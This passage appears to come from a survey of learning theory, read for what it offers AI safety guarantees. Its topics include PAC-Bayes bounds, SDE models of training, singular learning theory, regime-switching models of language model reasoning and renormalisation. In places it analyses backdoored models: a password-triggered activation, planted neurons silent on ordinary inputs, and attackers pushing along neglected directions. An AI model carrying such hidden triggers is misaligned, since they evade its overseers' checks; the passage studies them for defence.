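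Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, shows that a disagreement about the edge of chaos arose because a few unusual networks dominate the average, as in the spin-glass example. Simulations of single networks had placed the edge at a larger weight variance than the infinite-width theory, but calculations that averaged over networks had found no shift. Caesar finds that the edge moves up for a typical network and down for the average, by order 1/n in both cases.

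The finite-width correction had little effect on training. Caesar trained 100 tanh networks to recognise handwritten digits under each of several initialisation rules. All the networks had 96 layers of width 64. A standard rule gave an average accuracy of 71.3%. Initialising on the infinite-width edge of chaos, with a better-chosen bias variance and first layer, gave 89.3%. Adding the finite-width correction raised this to 90.3%, but that increase was within experimental error. The infinite-width theory therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement, even though the networks were deeper than they were wide.

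### Theories in which features are learned

Replacing 1/√n with 1/n in front of the one-layer network changes the infinite-width limit. To change the output by 1, each preactivation now has to move by about 1 rather than about 1/√n. The developer raises the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to allow these larger moves, so features change during training even at infinite width.

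Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment on this contrast, in which a network of 200 ReLU neurons learned to imitate one with three. When the researchers multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its neurons grew and lined up with the target's three neurons. When they multiplied it by 30, the neurons barely moved, though the loss still fell. Theorists call the first kind of training "rich" and the second "lazy".

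The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, extends the rich limit to deep networks. Theorists write each setting, such as the learning rate, as a constant times a power of the width, η = η₀ · n^c, and look for exponents c that keep training stable at infinite width. Every choice that neither explodes nor leaves the network unchanged leads either to a limit with frozen features or to one in which features evolve, and μP leads to the second.

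Dynamical mean-field theory describes training in such limits by following the whole population of neurons as a probability distribution that changes over time. Each neuron responds to averages over the population, such as how similarly the layer as a whole responds to two training examples, and those averages depend on what the neurons have learned. Theorists solve for both together to predict how a typical wide network develops, without tracking individual neurons.

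### Learning mechanics and its record so far

One success of learning mechanics is transferring learning rates from small models to large ones. Under the usual scaling, the best learning rate for a transformer falls as its width grows, so a rate tuned on a small model is too high for a large one. Under μP, the best rate stays nearly constant, so a developer can tune it on small, cheap models and use it on a large, expensive one. The infinite-width limits explain why transfer should work at very large widths, but not fully why it works so well at the widths used in practice.

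Another result concerns the curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss is a simple bowl with curvature h. A step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh, so if h exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. In experiments that used all the training data at each step, the largest curvature rose during training until it reached about 2/η, then stayed close to that value. For a learning rate of 0.02, 2/η is 100. Theorists now understand fairly well why the rise stops there, but have no quantitative explanation of why it starts in realistic networks.

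The best-known regularity is the neural scaling law, in which test loss falls as a power of the amount of data, parameters or computation. If the loss is proportional to data^(−0.1), for example, ten times the data lowers it by about 21%. The law is an observation that theory has yet to explain. Developers fit the exponent to smaller models and extrapolate. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponent in realistic settings.

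Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will eventually provide "rigorous foundations for AI safety work". They argue that governments can't easily regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe, and that a theory could identify the variables that matter for oversight and control. Researchers could also use it to test assumptions behind the search for circuits, such as the idea that a given skill depends on only a few components. These hopes are reasonable, but they depend on combining the theory with other methods. Simon and colleagues expect it to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, and they favour accurate predictions of the average case over worst-case bounds. We can't tell from a correct learning rate or test loss whether a model will help someone build a weapon.

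### Do these theories ignore the data?

Critics object that wide-network results hold almost regardless of the training data. A theory that makes the same predictions for sensible text and random characters can't explain behaviour that appears only after training on sensible text.

The objection is right about the earliest results, because the variance rule depends on an input only through its size, and χ hardly depends on the input at all. Schoenholz and colleagues' networks reached about 98% test accuracy on digits and 55% on photographs, but the same depth limit applied to both. The objection is less accurate for the neural tangent kernel, because the predicted test error depends on the training inputs and their labels. But the features still come from the random initial weights.

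Defenders reply that newer mean-field theories do depend on the data. In the rich limit, neurons adapt to structure in the inputs. For example, if only a few directions in a high-dimensional input matter for the task, the theory predicts that the first-layer weights grow along those directions. Such a theory could in principle predict a typical network's output on any input, including a rare one.

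Critics can answer that the data enter these equations only as a given distribution, and that the equations don't explain what makes text meaningful. Dynamical mean-field theory is also hard to apply in practice, because its averages cover every pair of training examples at every pair of times. With a million examples and 1,000 training steps, a table of them would have 10¹⁸ entries. Theorists therefore mostly solve simplified cases, often with random inputs and a simple rule to learn. Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data as an open problem. Mean-field theory doesn't have to ignore the data, but no one has yet used it to predict a dangerous behaviour of a language model.

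### Predicting an average and proving a bound on it

A scaling law can predict a model's average loss without guaranteeing anything. PAC-Bayes theorems do give a guarantee. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Let R(h) be the average loss of a network h over the input distribution, with each loss between 0 and 1, and let R̂(h) be its average loss on m independent training examples. Before seeing the examples, choose a distribution P₀ over networks, called the prior. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, every distribution Q over networks satisfies

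E_Q[R] ≤ E_Q[R̂] + √( [KL(Q‖P₀) + ln(2√m/δ)] / 2m ).

E_Q is the average over networks drawn from Q, and KL(Q‖P₀) measures how far Q departs from the prior. If Q is the prior restricted to a region with prior probability p, the KL term equals ln(1/p). *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) stresses the appeal of a bound that holds for any Q. The developer can choose Q after training and by any method, so the theorem doesn't require a trained network to resemble a random one. However, the bound weakens as Q moves further from the prior.

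For large networks the KL term can be enormous. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the probability of the neighbourhood of Pythia 31M at 1 in 10^360,000,000, which gives a KL of about 830 million if the prior is the distribution of random initial weights. Keeping the gap between average and training loss below 0.1 would then take about 41 billion independent examples. With fewer than about 400 million, the bound would allow a loss above 1 and so give no information. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) calls such bounds "vacuous" and attributes this largely to the huge number of parameters.

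A better prior can tighten the bound. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies models that train on problems whose answers a program can check. Its prior favours networks whose change from the model before this training has a short description. If the change fits into 10,000 bits and the prior gives it probability 2^(−10,000), KL is about 6,900. With a million examples and δ = 0.05, the average loss is then at most 5.9 percentage points above the training loss. But a developer who can't compress the change gets no useful bound.

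The same problem arises when developers optimise a prompt instead of the weights. A 50-word prompt from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a KL divergence of about 576 from a uniform prior over prompts, which makes the bound vacuous for 100 examples. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* therefore uses more informative priors. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) notes that bounds are now non-vacuous even for language models with billions of parameters, but only if the prior gives enough weight to networks that perform well.

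*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies language models that grade answers. It uses a tighter inequality, which helps most when the training error is low. With no training errors, the 5.9% in the example above falls to about 0.7%. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) applies PAC-Bayes less carefully to the rate of false statements, writing ln(1/δ) where the standard theorem has the larger ln(2√m/δ).

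Testing on held-out data usually gives a better guarantee than a PAC-Bayes bound. If a developer sets aside 10,000 random examples for testing, a standard inequality shows with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one, however large the network. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* also reports that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are much weaker than estimates from held-out data. However, PAC-Bayes bounds need no held-out data, and they help explain why a network that fits its training examples also does well on new ones. Both methods support claims only about average error on inputs from the same distribution as the examples.

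### What an average loss hides

The loss of a language model on a piece of text is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to that text. The unit is the nat. Suppose that a model behaves normally except on one prompt in a million, where its loss is 10 nats higher. On that prompt, it gives the correct text about 22,000 times less probability than it should. The average loss rises by

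10 × 0.000001 = 0.00001 nats.

The 300-million-parameter models that differed only in their random seed had final losses with a standard deviation of about 0.008, which is 800 times the size of the shift. If the loss varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1 nat, the developer would need 10 billion random prompts just to bring the sampling error down to the size of the shift. A scaling law can't predict the loss precisely enough to help, because retraining changes the third decimal place and the shift is in the fifth.

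Markov's inequality gives only a weak bound on how many prompts have a high loss. If the average loss is 2.5 nats, a quarter of all prompts could still have a loss of 10 nats or more. The loss also measures how well the model predicts text, not how much harm its answers do. If the training text contains working instructions for a poison, a model that reproduces them has a lower loss than one that doesn't.

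On the affected prompts alone, the mean loss rises by the full 10 nats, so a test with a few dozen of them would reveal the rare failure. But someone first has to work out which prompts are affected.

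## Random-process models of training and text generation

A random-process model describes change over time as a combination of drift, the average direction of movement, and noise, the random variation around it. Researchers have built such models of a network's weights during training and of a language model's internal state as it generates text. Unlike an average loss, such a model can give the probability of a specific bad event, such as a training run ending in an unwanted kind of solution or a conversation entering a bad state within T steps.

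### Training as drift and noise

Most networks are trained with some version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD draws a random batch of B training examples and computes the gradient ĝ of their average loss. It then moves the weights θ a small distance in the opposite direction, θ_new = θ − ηĝ, where η is the learning rate. The batch gradient ĝ equals ∇L, the gradient of the average loss L over all the training data, plus a random error whose variance is proportional to 1/B.

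If the steps are small, these errors accumulate like the kicks that a speck of dust gets from air molecules. Theorists therefore replace the steps with a stochastic differential equation (SDE),

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(η/B) · C(θ)^(1/2) dW.

One training step corresponds to time η, C is the covariance of the single-example gradients, and dW is a random increment with mean 0 and variance dt. The first term is the drift and the second is the noise.

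The learning rate and the batch size appear only in the ratio η/B, so doubling both leaves the equation unchanged. Developers call this the linear scaling rule and use it to choose a learning rate for larger batches. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) applies the same method to optimisers that adjust the step size during training, and finds that their learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) obtains the linear rule by adding up several consecutive steps, assuming the learning rate is far below a critical value. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) warns against deriving such rules from the equation alone. For example, multiplying both settings by κ gives the same final loss but makes training κ times faster per step, which the unchanged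 equation does not show.

### How long a run stays in one valley

The loss has many valleys, and noise can carry the weights over a pass from one valley into another. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, adapted a formula that physicists use for particles escaping from a well. The mean time to leave a valley is

τ = (2π/|H_b|) · exp[ (2BΔL/η) · ( s/H_a + (1−s)/|H_b| ) ].

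ΔL is the difference in loss between the pass and the valley floor. H_a and H_b are the curvatures of the loss along the escape route, at the floor and at the pass, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the route. Dividing τ by η gives the number of training steps. Curvature matters because gradient noise near a minimum is roughly proportional to it, so less noise pushes the weights out of a flat valley.

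Suppose that ΔL = 0.05, η = 0.1, B = 32 and both curvatures have size 5. The exponent is then 6.4, and the mean escape takes about 7,600 steps. Doubling the batch size to 64 doubles the exponent to 12.8, and the mean escape takes about 4.6 million steps. At this batch size, a 10% error in the height of the pass changes the estimated mean escape time by a factor of 3.6.

Xie and colleagues tested the formula on networks of width 10 trained on four small datasets, repeating each escape 100 times. The escape rate depended on batch size, learning rate and curvature as predicted, for escapes that took between 50 and 100,000 steps.

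The formula also gives the chance that a run ends in one kind of solution. If the weights move back and forth between two valleys for long enough, the time they spend in each is proportional to its escape time. In the example with B = 32, suppose a second valley on the other side of the same pass is equally deep but twice as curved, with s = 1/2. The exponent is 4.8 for this valley and 6.4 for the flatter one, so the weights leave the sharper valley about five times sooner, and a long run ends in the flatter valley 83% of the time. But a run of 1,000 steps would usually end before its first escape, and its result would depend on where it started.

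Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, proved upper and lower bounds on the mean time SGD takes to reach the lowest valley, using the actual discrete steps instead of the SDE. This time grows like exp(E/η), where η is the learning rate and E depends on the shape of the loss and on the noise. They illustrate this with a two-dimensional function that has three valleys. Starting in the middle valley, SGD sometimes went straight to the lowest one and sometimes fell into the third first. The third valley is harder to leave, so runs that fell into it account for most of the mean time. In 500 runs at each learning rate, the times formed two clusters, one for each route, so the mean described a typical run poorly.

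These results describe the training recipe but don't show which valley contains the safe networks. A developer would have to identify the valleys by other means, then find the lowest passes between them in a space with as many dimensions as the model has weights.

### Large steps and heavy-tailed noise

The stochastic differential equation (SDE) model of training fails when the steps are too large for the curvature. For a quadratic loss with curvature h, gradient errors of variance q and learning rate η, the SDE predicts that the weight will eventually fluctuate with variance ηq/(2h). The discrete steps give a variance of ηq/[h(2 − ηh)], which is larger by a factor of 2/(2 − ηh). This factor is 1.05 at ηh = 0.1 and 20 at ηh = 1.9. At ηh = 2, the threshold near which real networks often train, the true variance becomes infinite while the SDE still gives a finite value.

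Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, examined training on all the data at once. The noise term is then zero, and the SDE predicts a smooth descent that differs from what networks do. In practice, once the largest curvature S passes 2/η, the weights swing back and forth along the most curved direction. When they are a distance x from the middle of the swing, the gradient contains an extra term, ½x²∇S. Each step therefore also lowers S, which brings the network back to stability. Cohen and colleagues average over the swings to get the "central flow",

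dθ/dt = −∇L − ½σ²∇S,

where σ² is the average of x². They set σ² to the one value that stops S from rising above 2/η. The equation has no formal proof, but it closely predicted the smoothed path of training for six kinds of network. It was less accurate at large learning rates and for networks with ReLU neurons, and it is too expensive to compute for large models.

Later work models some of what the central flow leaves out. *Edge Flow* (2026) adds an equation for the size of the swings, and so reproduces how the curvature overshoots 2/η before settling. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026) adds the noise from small batches, which enlarges the swings and makes the curvature settle below 2/η. The gap is proportional to the noise variance, so doubling the batch size should roughly halve it. *Stochastic learning flow* (Schmid and Murray, 2026) follows the mean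 and covariance of the weights across many runs, and its covariance correctly becomes unstable at 2/η.

Schmid and Murray's equations fail when the distribution of weights is far from a bell curve. This is a serious limitation here because when runs divide between two valleys, the distribution has two peaks, and the mean may lie on the ridge between them, where no run ends. The newer equations describe the path of training better than the SDE does, but they don't replace the escape-time formula for calculating probabilities.

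The shape of the gradient noise also matters. Earlier researchers had argued that it has heavy tails, so very large errors are much more common than under a Gaussian distribution. One such error could throw the weights over a pass, which would make the pass's height matter less. Xie and colleagues reply that this finding came from pooling errors across different weights. When they compared errors across batches, the noise looked Gaussian for batches of more than 16 examples. But their evidence is about the bulk of the distribution, and Azizian and colleagues have to assume that the tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

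### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, predicts which kind of solution wins without following the path of training. It replaces SGD with Bayesian learning, which starts from a prior distribution over weights and reweights every setting by how well it predicts n training examples. The probability of a region of weight space is then proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, give the formula

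F ≈ n·ℓ + λ·ln n.

Here ℓ is the average training loss of the best solution in the region, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures its complexity. The talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* explains λ by the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum, which is proportional to ε^λ. If the loss is shaped like a bowl that curves upwards in d directions, λ is d/2. Directions that leave the loss unchanged add nothing to λ, so a broad, simple solution has a low λ.

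The loss term grows faster than the complexity term, so more data can change which solution is more probable. Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one, but a λ 20 lower. The log odds in favour of the simple solution are then 20 ln n − 0.01n. This is about +84 for 10,000 examples and −94 for 30,000, and it crosses zero near 19,800. Almost all the probability moves from the simple solution to the complex one within a narrow range of n.

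Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider a simple but misaligned solution and a complex, aligned one. Even if the aligned solution fits the data best, learning may favour the misaligned one until there is enough data. If both fit equally well, the odds in favour of the simpler one are n to the power of the difference in λ, where n is the number of training examples and λ measures a solution's complexity. With a million examples and a difference of 1, the odds are a million to one, and they increase with more data.

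These odds are very sensitive to λ. In the first example, where the difference in λ is taken to be 20, the odds at 21,000 examples are about 57,000 to 1 against the simple solution. If the true difference is 22, they are about 7,700 to 1 in its favour. The formula also omits smaller terms, which matter near the switch.

SGD also does not sample from the Bayesian distribution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this gap and point to an experiment by Carroll and others on transformers that infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. During training, the transformers first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ, then moved to one with a higher estimated λ that memorised the training tasks. This order matches the theory if more training steps act like more data. The result supports a prediction about which solution comes first, but it does not provide a tested probability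 that a run will end in either one.

### Text generation as drift and noise

In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) apply similar mathematics to language models writing out their reasoning. They recorded each model's hidden state, the list of activations in its final layer, at the end of each sentence. The data covered eight models and about 9,800 passages, with 40,000 steps from one sentence to the next. A hidden state typically has 2,048 or more numbers, so they kept only the 40 directions with the most variation, which accounted for about half of the variance.

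In their model, the hidden state h at sentence t changes according to

h_{t+1} = h_t + V(M_z Vᵀh_t + b_z) + noise,

where Vᵀ reduces the state to 40 numbers and V converts the result back. The matrix M_z and the offset b_z set the drift. Both depend on the current regime z, as does the size of the noise. There are four regimes, and a table gives the chance of switching from each to every other. An algorithm fits the regimes and the switching chances together, since nobody labels the sentences in advance.

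On passages not used for fitting, the model explained 68% of the variance in the next state according to the paper's text, or 74% according to its comparison table. A single linear rule explained 51%. The model transferred fairly well to new tasks but poorly to other language models. After fitting to Llama-2-70B on school mathematics problems, it explained 73% of the variance on that task, 65% when Llama answered general-knowledge questions, and 48% when Mistral-7B worked on the mathematics problems. Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that some regimes are failures of reasoning, but this is an interpretation of statistical clusters.

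A second experiment measured a bad regime more directly. The researchers inserted misleading prompts into conversations of about 50 sentences and repeatedly asked two models whether a false claim was true. Here the 40 directions kept about 87% of the variance. A version with three regimes (factual, uncertain and misinformed) predicted with 88% accuracy for Llama-2-70B and 85% for Gemma-7B whether the model would end up accepting the claim. A standard recurrent neural network reached 68% and 65%. But the researchers provoked these failures, so the figures don't show how well the method predicts rare, unprovoked ones.

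Another approach treats the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words) as interacting particles, with depth in the network playing the role of time. Each attention layer moves a token's activations towards a weighted average of the others. In the simplest version, two tokens with activations 0 and 1 that give weight 0.6 to themselves and 0.4 to each other move to 0.4 and 0.6. Repeating this step makes them cluster. Such a model could support a claim about how quickly the tokens of a typical input become alike inside the network. It has no regimes and doesn't describe how a conversation unfolds, so by itself it can't give the chance of entering a bad regime.

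### The chance of a bad regime within T sentences

A first-passage claim gives the probability that a process enters some state for the first time within T steps. Suppose that a chatbot is either in a safe state or a bad one, and that each sentence has a chance p of taking it from safe to bad. The probability of entering the bad state within T sentences is

1 − (1 − p)^T.

If a chatbot in the safe state has a 1 in 10,000 chance per sentence of entering the bad state, the chance that it does so at least once is 0.5% over 50 sentences and 9.5% over 1,000. If it then has a 0.2 chance per sentence of returning to the safe state, it spends 0.05% of its time in the bad state in the long run. An average over sentences would therefore look reassuring, even though almost one in ten 1,000-sentence conversations goes wrong at some point.

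The answer depends almost entirely on p, the quantity we can estimate least well from the data. In 40,000 recorded steps from the safe state, we would expect about four entries into the bad one. If we saw exactly four, the 95% confidence interval for p would be about 0.27 to 2.6 in 10,000. But we would have tens of thousands of observations for estimating the drift and noise within the safe state.

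| Assumption about p | Within 50 sentences | Within 1,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 throughout | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Low end of the interval | 0.14% | 2.7% |
| High end of the interval | 1.3% | 23% |
| 1 in 100 in 1% of conversations, 0 in the rest | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000, rising to 1 in 1,000 after sentence 50 | 0.5% | 62% |

Even the count of four entries into the bad state assumes that we can recognise that state. If the fitting algorithm wrongly assigns one safe sentence in 1,000 to the bad state, it adds about 40 false entries to the four real ones.

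We cannot safely calculate the probability of a rare switch between regimes from data on ordinary sentences, even when those data are plentiful. Carson and Reisizadeh compare switching to a particle escaping a well by crossing a barrier, at a rate proportional to exp(−ΔU/D), where ΔU is the barrier's height and D is the strength of the noise. If exp(−ΔU/D) is 1 in 10,000, underestimating D by 10% makes the predicted rate about 2.8 times too low. Ordinary sentences correspond to a particle near the bottom of the well, so they contain little information about the barrier.

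The last two rows of the table show what can go wrong when a model discards part of the hidden state. In the fourth row, a discarded direction records whether the user has raised a certain topic. The overall risk in long conversations is lower than the simple model predicts, but a long conversation on that topic almost always goes wrong, and an attacker can choose the topic. In the last row, a discarded direction drifts slowly as the conversation gets longer and eventually makes failure more likely. This drift could not be detected in passages of about four steps, the average length in Carson and Reisizadeh's main dataset.

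Keeping more of the variance may not solve the problem, because a direction with 0.1% of the variance could control the switch. Carson and Reisizadeh assume that the discarded directions hardly affect the drift. Their bound on this effect includes the relative size of the part of the drift that lies outside the 40 directions. They estimate this size at about 0.5, so the bound is too weak to justify the assumption, and any first-passage probability from the model depends on that assumption.

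## When fine detail can be ignored

Carson and Reisizadeh kept 40 directions of a language model's hidden state and discarded the rest, without a useful bound on the effects of the discarded directions. Greenspan and colleagues want to apply renormalisation to networks. This procedure from physics is a systematic way of deciding what a coarse description can leave out. A safety guarantee is difficult because an attacker may push a network along directions in which it rarely moves on ordinary inputs.

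### Averaging, rescaling and repeating

Renormalisation repeats two operations. Coarse-graining replaces each group of fine variables with a single coarse one, such as their sum or average. Rescaling then changes the units so that the new variables are comparable with the old. Each round slightly changes the couplings, which are the numbers that describe the system. After many rounds, some couplings have grown and others have shrunk almost to zero.

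A simple case starts with a large collection of independent random numbers from one distribution. Adding them in pairs and dividing each sum by √2 gives a collection half the size, and the step can then be repeated. Each round multiplies the cumulant of order r by 2^(1−r/2), so a nonzero mean grows, the variance stays the same, and the higher-order cumulants shrink toward zero.

| Statistic | Factor per round | Factor after ten rounds |
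|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.41 | 32 |
| Variance | 1 | 1 |
| Third cumulant (lopsidedness) | 0.71 | 1/32 |
| Fourth cumulant (heaviness of tails) | 0.5 | 1/1,024 |

Physicists call a direction relevant if it grows under this procedure, irrelevant if it shrinks and marginal if it does neither. Here the mean is relevant, the variance is marginal and all the higher cumulants are irrelevant. If the mean starts at zero and the cumulants are finite, the distribution approaches a bell curve, whatever its original shape. The bell curve is a fixed point, meaning that another round leaves it unchanged. Universality means that many different systems end up at the same fixed point.

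When a system has several couplings, physicists study small departures from a fixed point. One round multiplies a small departure δ by a matrix T. Physicists classify the eigenvectors of T, calling a direction relevant if its eigenvalue is larger than 1 in absolute value.

The claim that fine detail is irrelevant applies to numbers drawn at random. Suppose the original numbers are coin flips worth +1 or −1. After ten rounds, each value combines 1,024 flips and has a standard deviation of 1. Its distribution is so close to a bell curve that the probability of a value above 6 is about 10⁻⁹. But anyone who can set the coins by hand can turn them all to +1, which gives a value of 32.

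### What scale means in a network

In a magnet, each atom mainly influences its neighbours, so physicists average over neighbours and treat distance as the scale. The neurons in a layer have no such arrangement. For over a decade, researchers have nevertheless compared network depth to repeated coarse-graining. *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure* (2026) traces the idea to Mehta and Schwab, who established a formal correspondence in 2014 between one renormalisation method and restricted Boltzmann machines, an early kind of neural network. According to Greenspan and colleagues, later work suggested that these machines do not always find the large-scale features physicists want from renormalisation without further assumptions.

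Greenspan and colleagues list several candidates for the scale in a modern network, including the length of the stretch of text that a feature describes. The clearest case is diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. They settle the overall composition first and textures later, so the noise level orders the features from coarse to fine. Greenspan and colleagues expect language models to have several scales and think these will largely have to be found empirically. They don't claim that networks are renormalisable in the physicist's strict sense.

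In physics, "irrelevant" describes a direction in the space of possible theories. Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026) point out in *Relevant and Irrelevant* that a single trained network is only one point in that space, and that different inputs are different starting positions under the same fixed rule. A safety claim about a deployed model instead concerns directions among that model's own activations, so theorems from physics do not carry over automatically.

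### The proposed guarantee

Greenspan and colleagues want a tool that takes in a network's features, a cutoff between coarse and fine, and an observable with an error budget ε. The observable could be the model's score on a task or a measure of dangerous behaviour. The tool would return a smaller set of features, ranked by their effect on the observable, and a bound on the influence of everything it left out. They call the property that makes such a bound possible "separation of scales". It means that, given the coarse description, disturbances confined to the irrelevant directions would change the observable by at most ε.

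Let c be the coarse description, r the discarded components and X the observable. The strict form of the guarantee is

|X(c, r′) − X(c, r)| ≤ ε for every permitted c, r and r′.

The probabilistic form is

P( |X(c, r′) − X(c, r)| > ε | c ) ≤ δ,

where r and r′ are random draws from the distribution that the discarded components have when the coarse description is c.

The authors describe the strict bound as the ideal but think that a probabilistic one "can be reasonably achieved". A probabilistic bound supports a typical-case safety claim, or a rare-event claim if δ is small enough, over the distribution for which it was established. A worst-case claim needs the strict bound, because an attacker can choose an improbable r′. The authors also hope to show that adversarial fluctuations in the irrelevant directions cannot move the observable beyond a known tolerance, which would require the strict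 bound.

In physics, separation of scales usually depends on locality. Distant parts of a material influence each other only through what lies between them, so once we know the coarse variables, knowing the fine detail in one place is almost no help in predicting the fine detail far away. Greenspan and colleagues call this hierarchical conditional independence and want coarse-graining schemes for networks to preserve it. This is hard to do for a transformer, because its attention heads can connect any position in a text directly to any earlier one. Greenspan and colleagues note that even in physics, a badly chosen scheme can produce long-range interactions that the original system lacked.

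### A small variance and a large effect

Suppose that a network's output is f = x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent activations with mean 0 and variances 1 and 10⁻⁶. The variance of the output is

1 + 10² × 10⁻⁶ = 1.0001.

Dropping x₂ loses 0.0001 of this, or about 0.01%, so a method that ranks directions by variance would discard it. But a push of 0.5 along x₂ moves the output by 5, five times the output's usual standard deviation.

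The probabilistic guarantee holds easily in this example. With ε = 0.1, replacing x₂ by its mean changes the output by more than ε only if x₂ is more than 0.01 from zero, which is ten standard deviations. If x₂ is normally distributed, the probability of this is about 10⁻²³. If we know only the variance, Chebyshev's inequality still shows that the probability is at most 1%. The push of 0.5 is 500 standard deviations, and a normal distribution would produce a deviation that large about once in 10^54,000 draws, so we can ignore it when making a claim about random inputs.

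What the strict guarantee needs is a bound on sensitivity. Suppose that

|f(c, r′) − f(c, r)| ≤ K · ‖r′ − r‖

for every permitted c, r and r′, and that no permitted disturbance is larger than R. The output then changes by at most K·R, so we can set ε = K·R. Mathematicians call K a Lipschitz constant. In the example K is 10, so a tolerance of 0.1 allows pushes of up to 0.01. To withstand a push of 0.5 with the same tolerance, the network would need a K of 0.2 or less. The variance of x₂ appears nowhere in this calculation.

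The bound has to hold over the whole permitted set, and measuring slopes on ordinary inputs doesn't establish that. In the tampered network described earlier, the output's slope through the planted neurons was zero on ordinary inputs, but the attacker could move the output far outside its normal range. An attacker can usually reach x₂ only through the network's input, so a proof that no permitted input moves x₂ by more than 0.01 would also close the gap, by limiting R instead of K.

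### Dangerously irrelevant features

A coupling can also matter because it is small. Take a magnet whose energy depends on its magnetisation m as

F = −½m² + ¼um⁴.

The energy is lowest when the magnetisation m is 1/√u, which is 10 for u = 0.01 and 100 for u = 0.0001. At u = 0 the energy has no lowest point, so the theory gives no sensible value for the magnetisation. Physicists call the coupling u "dangerously irrelevant" in more than four dimensions, because it shrinks under coarse-graining, which usually means a coupling can be dropped, but the magnetisation can't be calculated without it.

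Greenspan and colleagues warn that a network may contain features of this kind, which shrink under coarse-graining but decisively affect large-scale behaviour. A hypothetical example is an activation that stays near zero until a password appears and then switches the model to a different set of answers. They conclude that the choice of observable matters. In the magnet, the energy near m = 0 hardly depends on u, so a physicist who measured only that energy would miss the problem.

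They describe three other ways a scheme can fail. It may order the components along a scale that doesn't match how the network organises its features. Its cutoff may not suit the resolution at which those features appear. Its measure of relevance may also miss detail that a computation needs, much as a layer's mean activation missed the one neuron the network relied on to close quotations.

In their account, the warning sign for all these failures is that discarding small components damages performance or changes another large-scale observable. This check detects only damage that occurs on the test inputs. Deleting x₂ in the example typically changes the output by about 0.01, so the scheme would pass a test on ordinary inputs. To find the problem, a tester would have to search for the most harmful perturbation along the discarded directions.

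### Evidence from weight matrices

In trained language models, small components sometimes matter even for average performance. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, studied this in the weight matrices of Pythia, a language model with 410 million parameters. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches each of a particular set of perpendicular input directions. They sorted each matrix's singular values into ten equal groups by size, then set one group to zero in all matrices of one type and measured how much worse the model predicted text.

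Removing the largest tenth did the most damage. But in the matrices that lead into and out of the ordinary neuron layers, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing groups from the middle, so a compression method that removes the smallest first would have started with the wrong group.

In a second experiment, Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, on a set of yes-or-no questions. When they removed the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning, accuracy stayed within the normal variation between random seeds, but it fell sharply when they removed the same tenth afterwards.

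The paper suggests that alignment training, which also comes late, may depend on small singular values, so compressing an aligned model could undo its alignment. This is plausible, but the experiment tested question answering, not alignment. The same paper also contains a counterexample, an image classifier that had learned features and lost almost no accuracy when the researchers removed the smallest 20% of its singular values. A second classifier, trained in the lazy regime where weights barely move, lost a good deal. Whether the small values matter therefore depends on how the network was trained.

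### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each direction corresponds to one recognisable concept. Greenspan and colleagues treat dictionary size as a kind of resolution, since a "scientist" direction in a small dictionary may split into separate directions for Einstein and Turing in a larger one. On this view, the discarded detail is the part of the activations that the sum misses.

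In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined the part of the activations that sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct, using two Gemma models and one Llama model. This error could be partly predicted from the original activations, so it is not patternless noise. In all but the first and last few layers, a linear formula applied to the activations accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared size. A similar formula predicted 15% to 72% of the error itself. Larger and smaller autoencoders also had large errors on mostly the same pieces of text.

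The rest of the error is harder to remove. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the part that no linear formula could predict stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active directions was fixed. Engels and colleagues also replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's approximation and ran the rest of the model. Both parts of the error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so a larger dictionary may still leave an error that affects the output.

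The usual score can also make the remainder look much smaller than it is. In many language models, a few enormous activations put nearly all of a layer's variance along one direction. Let w be that direction's share of the variance. An autoencoder that reproduces this direction almost perfectly gets a good score even if it does badly on everything else. The unexplained fraction of the other variance is larger than the reported figure by a factor of

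1/(1 − w).

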